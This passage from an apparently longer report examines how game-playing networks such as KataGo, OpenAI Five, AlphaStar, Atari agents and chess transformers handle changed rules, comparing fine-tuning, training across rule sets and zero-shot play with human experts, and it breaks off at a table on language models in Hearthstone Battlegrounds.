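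These results combine two kinds of adaptation, since the networks learned both to play without certain pieces and to set problems for human opponents. The matches were against people, so the scores don't show whether a network trained from scratch on odds games would be stronger.

### Which changes suit a trained network

Transfer requires matching the two games' inputs and moves, but *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) notes that it can still fail because the games' goals or best strategies differ. The paper proposes describing games by shared concepts to predict whether the policy, the value estimates or only the features inside the network will carry over.

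When the goal changes, a useful guide to whether transfer will help is how well the old winning strategy still works. In the zigzag version of Connect-4, every old way of winning still works, and in Connect-5 a row of four is a step towards the new goal. Networks learned both games much faster with transfer. McEwan and Thielscher found negative transfer when some old ways of winning became losses, as in Connect-4 with the goal inverted. Yet inverted Breakthrough was one of their greatest successes, and 11×11 Hex transferred well to misère Hex. Although inverting the goal reliably ruins zero-shot play, a network can still learn the new game quickly in some cases.

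The source network also has to play its own game well. The failed transfers from Diagonal Hex suggest that a poorly trained network can be worse than random weights, even when the same rule change does little harm to a better network.

By these standards, most of the nine chess variants look like good candidates for fine-tuning. They keep the board, the pieces and checkmate, and AlphaZero's ordinary chess network is a very strong source. Pawn-sideways chess is a less certain candidate because it changes the value of the pieces so much. The prediction still needs a test, since SpireZero's second update left the goal of its game unchanged, yet continued training saved hardly any time.

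## Training one network on many rule sets

Fine-tuning adapts a network after the rules change, but a team can also prepare for changes by varying the rules during the original training and telling the network which ones apply to each game. The network's policy and value estimates then depend on the rules as well as the position. If the rules later change to another set within the range it trained on, the network needs no further training.

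Giving the network the current rules as input is as important as varying them during training. Suppose White wins from a certain position under one rule and loses under another, and each rule applies in half the training games. Without the rule as an input, the network makes the smallest average error by predicting an even result, which is wrong in every game. With the rule as an input, it can learn the correct result for each case.

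### The rules that KataGo practises

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Countries, clubs and servers disagree about the details. Wu notes that nearly all the major Go programs modelled on AlphaZero were built for one board size and one set of rules. In KataGo's 19-day training run of 2019, the program instead drew the following settings at random for each game:

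| Setting | What it governs | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Ko | Repetition. Positional superko forbids recreating any earlier board position. Situational superko forbids it only if the same player would be to move. | Each rule in half the games |
| Suicide | Whether players may make a move that removes their own stones | Allowed in half the games |
| Komi | Points given to White for moving second, typically 7.5 | Normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, rounded to a whole or half point; in 5% of games, a standard deviation of 10 |
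| Board size | From 9×9 to 19×19 | 19×19 in 37.5% of games, rising to 50% after two days; otherwise smaller, with 18×18 ten times as common as 9×9 |

In another 5% of games, Black could receive up to three free moves at the start, as a weaker player might in a handicap game. Wu wanted KataGo to be useful to amateurs analysing their own games, which are often played under unusual conditions and contain mistakes that strong programs would never make.

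These proportions imply that KataGo rarely trained on the exact game Wu tested it on. The test games used a 19×19 board, a komi of 7.5, positional superko and legal suicide. If the program drew each setting independently, only about 2% of its 4.2 million training games, or roughly 80,000, had that combination. KataGo still finished 76 Elo points above ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation. It must have learned most of what it knew about the test game from games under slightly different rules.

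The comparison does not show how much randomising the rules slowed learning or weakened play, because KataGo also had many improvements that made it learn faster. Wu thought both effects were very likely limited, but did not train a version with fixed rules to check.

### How the rules enter the network

KataGo's network receives 18 grids that describe individual points on the board and ten numbers that describe the game as a whole. Five of the ten numbers record whether recent moves were passes. The other five cover the rules: one for komi, two for the ko rule, one for suicide, and one for whether komi and board size together make an odd or even total.

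A layer converts the ten numbers into one number for each internal channel and adds it to that channel at every point on the board. Changing a rule therefore shifts the channels' values across the whole board before later layers process them.

A simplified unit shows how the komi input can change an evaluation. Suppose Black leads by 7 points before komi, so the stones contribute +7 to the unit's total. The unit outputs this total, or 0 if it is negative. KataGo divides komi by 15, so with Black to move and a komi of 6.5, the input is −6.5/15. A weight of 15 turns this back into −6.5, and the unit outputs 7 − 6.5 = 0.5. With a komi of 7.5, the total is −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. Later layers can use any positive output as a sign that Black is winning. A real network would spread this comparison over many units.

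The network receives the board size through a grid that marks which points are on the board and through the global pooling step, not as a separate number. The pooling step also multiplies each channel's average over the board by (width − 14)/10, which is −0.5 on a 9×9 board and 0.5 on a 19×19 board. The value output uses another term based on the square of the width, because scores depend on the number of points on the board. An average lead of 0.1 per point gives a total lead of 8.1 on 9×9 and 36.1 on 19×19.

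### One position under two scoring rules

All the games in the 2019 run used area scoring, which counts a player's stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts surrounded points and captured stones but not stones on the board. According to the KataGo project, its next major run, from December 2019 to June 2020, added support for Japanese rules.

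The two methods usually agree on the winner, but the result of a close game can depend on which one applies. In an invented position at the end of a 9×9 game with a komi of 7.5, Black's stones and surrounded points total 44, White's total 36, and one neutral point between them is empty. Both players have made the same number of moves, no dead stones remain, and it is Black's turn. Black can fill the neutral point, or pass and let White fill it.

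| Scoring rule | Black fills the point | Black passes and White fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 45 − 36 − 7.5 = 1.5, so Black wins | 44 − 37 − 7.5 = −0.5, so White wins |
| Territory | 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, so Black wins | 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, so Black wins |

Under territory scoring, Black's lead before komi is 8 whether Black fills the neutral point or passes, because a stone there earns nothing. A network for both rule sets has to learn that Black must fill the point when the scoring input indicates area scoring, and that passing is equally good when it indicates territory scoring. KGS, an online Go server, warns human players that under area scoring it is easy to overlook a neutral point, pass and lose a point.

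The scoring rule can change which player wins under perfect play. According to the analysis in KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, perfect play on a 9×9 board leaves Black ahead by 7 points before komi under area scoring and by 6 under Japanese rules. With a komi of 6.5, Black should therefore win by half a point under area scoring and lose by half a point under Japanese rules.

The scoring rule also affects which openings are playable. Under area scoring, the two players normally divide all 81 points between them. If Black has a points, Black's lead is a − (81 − a) = 2a − 81, which is always odd, so the lead changes in steps of two, whereas under Japanese rules it can change by one. A slight inaccuracy may therefore lose the game under Japanese rules but leave the score unchanged under area scoring. When Black opens on the 4-4 point, KataGo finds only two good replies for White under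 Japanese rules, but many more under area scoring.

Komi also affects which moves the program chooses. Some versions of KataGo avoid opening in the centre of a 9×9 board when komi is low and Black is ahead, but tend to open there when komi is high and Black is behind. This may be because the central opening leads to complicated games, which suit the player who is behind.

### What variety costs

KataGo trained on many board sizes and could still compete with programs specialized for one. In May 2020 it topped the 9×9 rankings on CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other, using the same networks it used for larger boards. Many of its opponents were trained specially for 9×9. Against the strongest of these, KataGo won almost half its games, lost one and drew the rest.

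Specialisation still seems to help. KataGo's developers later fine-tuned a network for 9×9 and expect it to analyse that size much better than the main networks do. Earlier networks had rated Black's opening move on the 3-4 point as playable after deep analysis, but the fine-tuned network found a reply that appears to win for White. The improvement may come from the narrower focus, the additional training or both.

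To measure how much variety slows learning, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI compared early training on Dota 2 hero pools of different sizes, drawing each team at random from the pool. For a fair comparison, they tested every agent on the same five heroes. With 80 heroes in the pool, the agent learned about 0.8 times as fast as with 17.

The slowdown is small given how much variety the larger pool adds. A pool of 17 heroes allows 6,188 different teams of five, while a pool of 80 allows about 24 million. Each of the five test heroes appeared on a given team in 29% of games with the smaller pool but only 6% with the larger one. If the agent had learned each hero separately, its progress on those five would have slowed almost fivefold. Much of what it learned with one hero must therefore have been useful with others.

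Berner and colleagues suggest that an agent with 80 heroes could reach the level of Rerun, their agent trained from scratch, with about 20% more training (180 PFlops/s-days instead of 150). They caution that the slowdown might grow later in training, and there is good reason to expect this. Early on, an agent learns skills that nearly every hero needs, such as moving around the map, collecting gold and attacking buildings. At a professional level, more depends on the details of particular heroes and combinations. OpenAI's attempt to expand the main agent to 25 heroes fell short of professional level, which also suggests that the slowdown grows.

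The measurements also don't cover how well the agent played the other 75 heroes. Single runs can be unreliable too. A run with a pool of only five heroes began far behind the others, although its training games were the closest to the test. Berner and colleagues attribute the poor start to instability in that run but did not investigate it in detail.

### Variety as a way to learn

The random starting attributes and items in OpenAI Five's training games also prepared it for human opponents. The agent followed a fixed list when buying items in real matches, but people could buy anything, and the random items gave it practice against other choices.

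Randomising the strength of Roshan, a powerful monster, also helped the agent discover the reward for killing it. Early in training the agent was too weak to kill Roshan, and by the time it was strong enough it would have learned to stay away. SpireZero similarly kept refusing a card after the card had become good again. OpenAI set Roshan's health anywhere from zero to its full value, so that even a weak agent sometimes won the fight.

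The agent tended to keep all five heroes together, so OpenAI randomly assigned heroes to different parts of the map and penalised them for leaving. A later test found that this added variety made little difference.

### AlphaStar's races and maps

StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units and ways of fighting. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained each agent to play all three races on ten maps, whereas DeepMind had trained a separate agent for each race for the original AlphaStar. They acknowledged that this is harder, because agents typically play better when trained on only one race.

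These agents learned from recordings of human games instead of self-play. The researchers selected about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22% and gave the network each player's rating as an input. When the agent played, they set this input to its highest value so that it would imitate the best players. KataGo's rule inputs work the same way, since both kinds of input indicate which part of a mixed collection of games applies to the current game.

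The recordings came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2 of StarCraft II and spanned two balance patches. Mathieu and colleagues considered the rule differences small enough to ignore, so they mixed games from different versions without telling the agent which one it was playing. They point out that each recording includes its version number, which researchers could add as an input. That would help an agent distinguish versions already in the data, but could not prepare it for the next patch.

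The best agents trained on all three StarCraft II races won 90% of games against an earlier AlphaStar agent that had also learned by imitation. The new agents also had a better architecture and better learning methods, so this result does not measure how much playing strength an agent loses by covering all three races.

### Rules that nobody thought to vary

Designers can vary only the rules they foresee changing when they train a network. The 2019 version of KataGo had no input for the scoring rule. On an empty 9×9 board with a komi of 6.5, its network would have received the same input under area scoring and Japanese rules, so it would have given the same evaluation, although the correct evaluations are opposite. Search would reveal the difference near the end of a game, where the simulator can count the score, but not on the first move.

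A network can learn to use a rule input only if training varies it. The network could also receive a setting for simple ko, a more permissive repetition rule, but its 2019 training games used only the two superko rules.

At the start of 2021, KataGo corrected its Japanese-like rules, which had mishandled certain positions with two kos. The network's inputs do not record this change, so networks trained under the old rules may still misjudge these positions even in the updated program, as the KataGo project warns. According to the release notes, new networks would have to adjust gradually through further training.

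Some unforeseen rules are harmless. Many Chinese tournaments forbid one repeating manoeuvre, and KataGo's developers expect a network trained under simple ko to work if the program bans the move. The manoeuvre is rare, and banning it changes little else about the game.

Developers usually train separate networks for larger changes. KataGo can now play on boards up to 50×50, but the project recommends a special network for the largest ones. In *Recent Releases of katagomo*, hzyhhzy describes using different engines for different Gomoku rules and withdrawing from a tournament that did not allow this.

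Video game patches are especially hard to anticipate. OpenAI could randomise a hero's movement speed because the game already had a number for it, but could not have trained its agent on Lich's new abilities before Valve invented them. The network also had no input that could describe those abilities. A general language model can at least read a description of a new ability, without a separate input for each possible rule.

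Training on many rule sets also doesn't guarantee good play in every situation under those rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents that lose to amateurs beat KataGo in over 97% of games by playing unusually, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained opponents overcame all of them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cut a known opponent's success rate from 70% to 24% on a set of 24 existing games by adding transformer layers to a Go network. KataGo's training switched to transformers in August 2026, but one of the defences that failed in Tseng and colleagues' tests was also a transformer.

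## Play under changed rules without retraining

Soemers and colleagues tested zero-shot play, meaning play without retraining, in board games. Results ranged from winning every game on a larger Hex board to losing every game of misère Hex. Studies of Atari games and chess show in more detail which skills survive a change, and some also tested people on the same changes.

### Atari games made easier

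Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, compared agents' scores on Atari games with their scores on altered versions of the same games. Each agent learned from its score in a single-player game, not by self-play, and the game's own fixed program controlled any opponent, as in Pong and Boxing. The agents did not search ahead, so, like OpenAI Five, they depended entirely on what they had learned in training.

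Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames per second. The tests covered 17 games and 32 variations, and no agent had trained on any of the variations. Because the games' source code is not public, the researchers changed the games by overwriting their memory while they ran. One change stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. Another removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

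The researchers designed most of the variations to be easier than the original game, or at least no harder. If an agent does worse on an easier variation, the cause is what it learned, because added difficulty can't explain the drop.

### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, an agent can play well for the wrong reason. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The built-in opponent keeps moving its paddle toward the ball's height, so the two are nearly always about level. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but need not do so elsewhere.

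A hypothetical example shows why training does not correct the shortcut. Suppose the agent estimates the ball's height as 0.2 times the true height plus 0.8 times the height of the opponent's paddle. When the ball and paddle are both at 60, the estimate is also 60, so there is no error to learn from. If the opponent instead stands still at 20 while the ball travels to 60, the estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28, and the agent misses.

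Blüml and colleagues made this change in Pong, keeping the opponent still after it returned the ball. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. The score of the agent trained with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, fell from 18 to −15.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, explains why the fault is hard to notice. Maps of the parts of the picture that influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent seems to be playing sensibly. Only a change to the game exposes the shortcut. Hiding the opponent also left agents unable to catch the ball.

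Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the altered Pong for 10 million frames. These agents scored 18.1 on the altered game, while agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on ordinary Pong and −12.6 on the altered game. The network could therefore learn the altered game at least as well as the ordinary one.

### How far the scores fell

Scores in different games are not comparable, so Blüml and colleagues calculated the change relative to an agent that acts at random:

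change = [(new score − random score in the new version) − (old score − random score in the old version)] / |old score − random score in the old version|.

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO therefore went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a change of about −85%. A value near −100% means the agent has become no better than random.

The table below gives raw scores for some of the changes. PPO and IMPALA both learned from screen images. IMPALA used a more elaborate network and many machines collecting games in parallel. The last column gives the scores of human participants in the same study.

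| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
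| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every type of agent did worse on average, although some scores rose. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel cut the score of DQN, an older and simpler agent, from 4,173 points to 1,314, and moving them three pixels cut it to 475. Changing only the colours in River Raid cut PPO's score from 16,186 points to 368, below the score of about 1,476 for random play in the recoloured game.

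IMPALA held up best among the agents that learned from the screen. Its average score on the variations stayed above that of professional human game testers, even though it lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games used in the comparison with people. The average could stay that high because IMPALA had started far above the professionals in some games. In Space Invaders with the shields moved three pixels, it lost over a quarter of its score and still had about five times as much as a professional, counting from random play. The professionals' scores come from the original games, so IMPALA has not been shown to beat experts at the altered ones. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of its training that might explain its advantage but did not test them separately.

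Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions coped better with colour changes than agents that receive raw pixels, because recolouring a boxer does not move it. The best of them, SCoBots, uses a decision tree over such a list to choose actions. Its performance fell by 20% overall, the smallest drop of any agent type, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Changes to how the game works still caused large drops for all the object-based agents on most games, since an agent with a correct list of objects can still follow the wrong one.

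### People under the same changes

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and analysed the results of 128 of them, aged 18 to 73. Each person practised the original version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games.

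The two exceptions were Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The altered Bank Heist adds police cars that constantly chase the player. People's average score fell from 269 to 242, while every screen-based agent tested on it scored zero. In Ms. Pac-Man, people lost about a third of their score in the new maze. The researchers suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer existed. The second explanation would be a human case of the overfitting the researchers found in the agents.

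This contrast probably overstates the typical gap between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did worse on them and the researchers expected that people would not. People also played the altered version last, after more practice, and no comparison group spent the final 15 minutes on the original game. They could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The averages are also rough, with around eight people per game, and in Pong the plausible ranges for the two versions overlap almost entirely.

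Some of the agents' failures also have little to do with adapting to new rules. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey, but agents learn to collect points by punching monkeys. The version without dangers has no monkeys to punch, and when Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents on it, they scored zero too. The same happened in Donkey Kong without its rolling barrels, where people reached 50,000 points. Removing the obstacles makes the game easier for a person who knows the aim is to reach the top, but it may not help an agent that must find its first reward by chance.

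Retraining helped in the other seven of the nine variations. For example, in a version of Boxing where the player can use only one arm, the original agents scored 1.9 and the retrained agents scored 82.2, close to the original agents' 90.9 with two arms. People did worse with one arm, so some changes that agents can adapt to by retraining are not easy for people.

The drops also occur in other software. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt Atari games from scratch and tested PPO agents on variations of 15 of them. The agents lost performance on most of the variations, including simplifications. The researchers caution that a variation may change the aim or the best strategy, in which case a lower score is not clear evidence that the agent had learned a shortcut. Retraining is also fast in their version of the games, where a PPO agent learning from the screen can complete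 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

### A chess network that never searches

In chess, researchers can measure whether a player follows the rules separately from how well it plays, whereas an Atari score combines the two. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and reads each position as a line of text. Its training data was about 525 million positions, each labelled with the move Stockfish rated best, rather than games of self-play. It plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without searching, and nothing prevents that move from being illegal.

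Before training, the researchers removed every position that players can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on those positions and on others unlike anything in its training.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
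| From ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.73% | 52.2% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network's play became much weaker, but most of its moves were still legal. With a board full of knights, it chose a legal move nine times out of ten, but hardly ever a good one. Its few illegal moves in the puzzles were all attempts to move a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king to attack. This happened in 4 of 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

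Agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of move quality, especially at the start of a game, when several moves are about equally good. Puzzles usually have a single right answer, which makes agreement more likely. The low figure for Chess960, the variant that shuffles the back rank, reflects the stage of the game as well as the unfamiliar arrangement. A comparison with ordinary opening positions would separate the two effects, but the researchers did not report one. The network still did much better than random choice, which would agree with Stockfish about 5% of the time because there are at most 20 legal moves at the start.

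In 72% of 959 Chess960 starting positions, the network opened by moving the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in 28% of the positions and spread its other choices over many moves. The best first move depends on where the pieces stand, but the network mostly played the same few moves regardless.

The difficulty of the positions probably doesn't explain this. Colodro (2026), in *Quantifying complexity in Chess960*, reports that Marc Barthelemy analysed all 960 starting arrangements with chess engines and found the standard one statistically typical in its first-move advantage and complexity. It differs from the others in how often people and programs have practised it.

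### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play complete games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. For Horde, they used Fairy-Stockfish, a related program for chess variants. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. The network also played people and programs on Lichess, an online chess server.

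| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Share of points against the five engines | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among the six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranks | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

Small error rates add up over a game. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal choice in 40 moves would be about 3% in ordinary chess, 23% in Chess960 and 81% in Horde.

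To vary the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides. The network took over from a position reached by strong play, but it still earned far fewer points than in ordinary chess. The engines' advantage in Chess960 therefore did not come only from the first few moves.

In Horde, the network won 76 of 500 games. The researchers' table implies 31 wins as White and 45 as Black, though their text gives 76 for Black alone. Playing Black is closer to what the network had learned, because Black has the usual army and capturing pieces is useful in both games. The input did not indicate that White could not be checkmated or that Black's aim had changed, so the network could not detect that it was playing a different game.

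The Lichess ratings make Chess960 look much less damaging. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so both sides play worse when the pieces start elsewhere. This is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. They come from 100 games each of ordinary chess and Chess960, and 50 of Horde. The opponent was human in 14% of the ordinary games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and the average opponent was rated 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Chess960. Each variant also has its own pool of rated players.

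### Why search reduces the damage

Stockfish keeps more of its strength in Chess960 because it works out much of its play afresh in every position. Suppose that, a few moves into a game, a habitual pawn advance would expose a rook to a bishop on an unusual square. A program that searches with the correct rules proceeds as follows:

1. It makes the pawn move on its internal board and generates Black's legal replies, including the capture of the rook.
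2. It evaluates the position after the capture and finds White a rook behind.
3. It lowers its estimate of the pawn move by about five pawns and chooses another move.

The network without search goes straight from the position to a move. It avoids the mistake only if its training included something similar enough.

A searching program still has to evaluate the positions where its search stops. An evaluation designed for standard chess remains largely sound in Chess960, because the pieces move as before and the aim is still checkmate. It is not sound in Horde, which ordinary Stockfish cannot play at all. Fairy-Stockfish can play Horde because its developers programmed in the variant's rules and aims.

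The networks in these Atari and chess tests played without search, so their performance probably fell more than that of a searching program, such as AlphaZero, would with an equally outdated network.

### Chess experts away from familiar positions

Human experts, like networks, owe part of their strength to familiar situations. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) tested chess players who specialised in different openings on problems from inside and outside their own area. On positions from their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, removes most of that advantage.

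Yet the best players in ordinary chess are mostly also the best in Chess960, now often called Freestyle chess. TarjeiJS (2025), in *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings*, describes the variant's first rating list, which covered 578 players. Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana took the top three places, in the same order as on the ordinary list. There were exceptions lower down, such as D. Gukesh, the world champion, who was 26th, 21 places below his ordinary ranking.

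The list drew on only five events, and the article does not explain how the organisers set the starting ratings. If they used ordinary chess ratings, some of the agreement was built in from the start. More fundamentally, ratings only compare players with one another, so they cannot show whether grandmasters as a group play worse in Chess960, or by how much. The list is still good evidence that general chess skill carries over.

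### Bridge experts under new rules

An experiment with bridge players comes closer to measuring that loss. Bridge is a card game in which two partnerships bid on how many rounds they will win, then play the cards. In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had experts and novices play modified versions against a computer. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that the experts still outperformed the novices, but that changes to the game's deep structure gave experts more trouble than novices, while changes to its appearance gave novices more trouble.

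According to *Expertise as mental set*, the change that experts found harder to adapt to was in the bidding procedure. The paper also cites a similar result from accounting, in which experts were less likely than novices to apply a new tax rule correctly just after reading about it. A likely reason is that experts have many habits that depend on how bidding works, and must suppress them while working out what to do instead. A new procedure makes little difference to novices, who have few such habits.

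An expert's performance can therefore drop more than a novice's and still be better. In the altered version of Atari Pong, IMPALA's lead over random play shrank by about 10% and people's grew by about 55%, yet IMPALA scored 6 and people −12. The loss is useful for studying adaptability, but someone choosing a player for the new game should look at the score after the change.

Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules creates a new game in which bridge experts are no longer experts, so they do not think such studies show that experts are inflexible in their own field. This is a reasonable point about expertise. But a patch or variant also creates a partly new game, so the bridge experiment matches the situation of a trained agent.

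Bilalić and colleagues tested flexibility under the normal rules of chess by giving players problems with two solutions, a familiar one and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. But the stronger the players were, the less it affected them.

They also describe a 1990 experiment by Saariluoma that shows how specific this interference is. When a familiar solution was available, only 11% of the solutions players chose were the best one. A second group got the same problems with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% of those players found the best solution. The groups had only six players each, but the difference is large. The players in the first group probably had the skill to find the better move but stopped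 looking once they had an acceptable one. Unlike a person who notices that the familiar answer has failed, a network with fixed weights and no search cannot start looking again.

### Adequate play and expert play

The people in the Atari study adapted within minutes but played at a modest level. They averaged −15 in ordinary Pong and 460 in ordinary Kangaroo, compared with 14.6 and 3,035 for professional testers. They had practised for less than half an hour, so they had little specialised skill to lose. Their results are evidence that people can quickly reach an adequate level in a changed game, but not that experts keep their level. The bridge results suggest that experts play somewhat worse at first.

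The chess network also played Chess960 adequately without retraining. Its rating was higher than those of 43% of Chess960 players on Lichess, although its training had included no shuffled starting positions. It could not improve by playing more games because its weights stayed fixed.

Practice time is also a misleading basis for comparing people with agents. Participants in the Atari study had at most half an hour with a game before it changed, while most agents had the equivalent of 39 days. But the participants were 33 years old on average. They had crossed roads, climbed ladders and watched balls bounce, and they could recognize a boxer whatever color shirt he wore. The agents started from random weights and learned everything from one game. The study therefore cannot show whether people adapted faster because they learn in a better way or because they had much more earlier experience.

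## Language models and coding agents given new rules

OpenAI Five could learn about a new rule only by playing games under it, but a language model can read the rule. Researchers have used this ability in three ways:

- The language model reads the rules and chooses every move itself.
- The language model turns the rules into a program, and a tree search uses that program to choose moves.
- A coding agent, which is a language model that writes, runs and corrects software by itself, builds a specialised player for the game.

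### Familiar rules in unfamiliar positions

A model that is going to play by new rules must at least be able to apply rules it already knows to positions it has not seen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
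- Nearly familiar positions come from ten random legal moves by each side and do not appear in the database.
- Random positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish measured how much the move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn. This loss was capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets where the paper's text reports it. Some of the GPT-5 figures are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

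| | Familiar | Nearly familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

The rules are the same in all three groups, so a player that had fully learned them would not make more illegal moves on a strange board. Leela Chess Zero made no illegal moves. Mészáros and colleagues' much smaller network, trained only on chess, still chose legal moves 90% of the time on boards crowded with knights. Formatting explains part of Claude's result, because 14.4% of its answers, nearly half of those counted as illegal, contained no readable move.

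The loss figures are harder to interpret. Average loss was about 14 times higher in the worst group than in the best for Leela Chess Zero, and about 16 times higher for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Random positions may offer more ways to lose a piece. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider the illegal moves their stronger evidence.

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, helped a great deal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on each random position and 3,400 on each familiar one. The loss fell by about 547 points in random positions and only 40 in familiar ones, but each token reduced it by a smaller percentage in random positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite the percentages and suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. The larger fall in points, however, looks more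 like extra calculation making up for missing experience.

All of these models have since been superseded, and Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the study does not show what current models can do at higher reasoning settings.

### Chess-trained language models

Fine-tuning a language model on chess raises its scores, but the improvement may be narrow. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with their best moves. Nearly all of the positions came from 13.3 million online puzzles. On 600 positions from other checkmate puzzles, KinGPT found a correct move 84.6% of the time, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a 2023 model with 3 billion parameters trained on chess games, commentary and websites. KinGPT also outscored C1-4B, a 2026 model trained to explain its moves, across 20 kinds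 of puzzle.

KinGPT's results show that a high puzzle score is poor evidence of understanding. They don't prove that the larger models lack understanding, because KinGPT can't explain anything or discuss the game.

Another version of KinGPT, trained on positions from Stockfish's games, found the right move only 2.2% of the time, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. Tang attributes this mainly to the kind of position it trained on, but it also trained on about 240 times fewer positions, which could explain much of the failure.

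Tang then tried checking a general model's moves instead of training it on chess. RedPajama, an older model with 3 billion parameters, chose the right move 1.2% of the time on its first attempt and 2.0% with ten attempts. When a chess engine checked each attempt and the model received an explanation of what was wrong, it reached 21.2%, and its share of legal answers rose from 19.3% to 95.3%. Applying this approach to a new variant requires somebody to first write a program that knows the variant's rules.

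### Knowing the rules and choosing well

Newer models can apply written rules accurately and still choose poor moves. In *Build, Don't Play*, Ma and Wang (2026) tested them on Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a game where eight players buy and arrange creatures that then fight automatically. The game has nearly a thousand interacting cards, heroes and other objects. Each task described the situation in text and included the rules of every card shown. In some tasks, the model only had to predict the effect of the rules, such as each creature's strength after a spell. In others, it had to make the best choice, such as which creature should receive a shield.

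| | Applying the rules | Choosing well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 63% |
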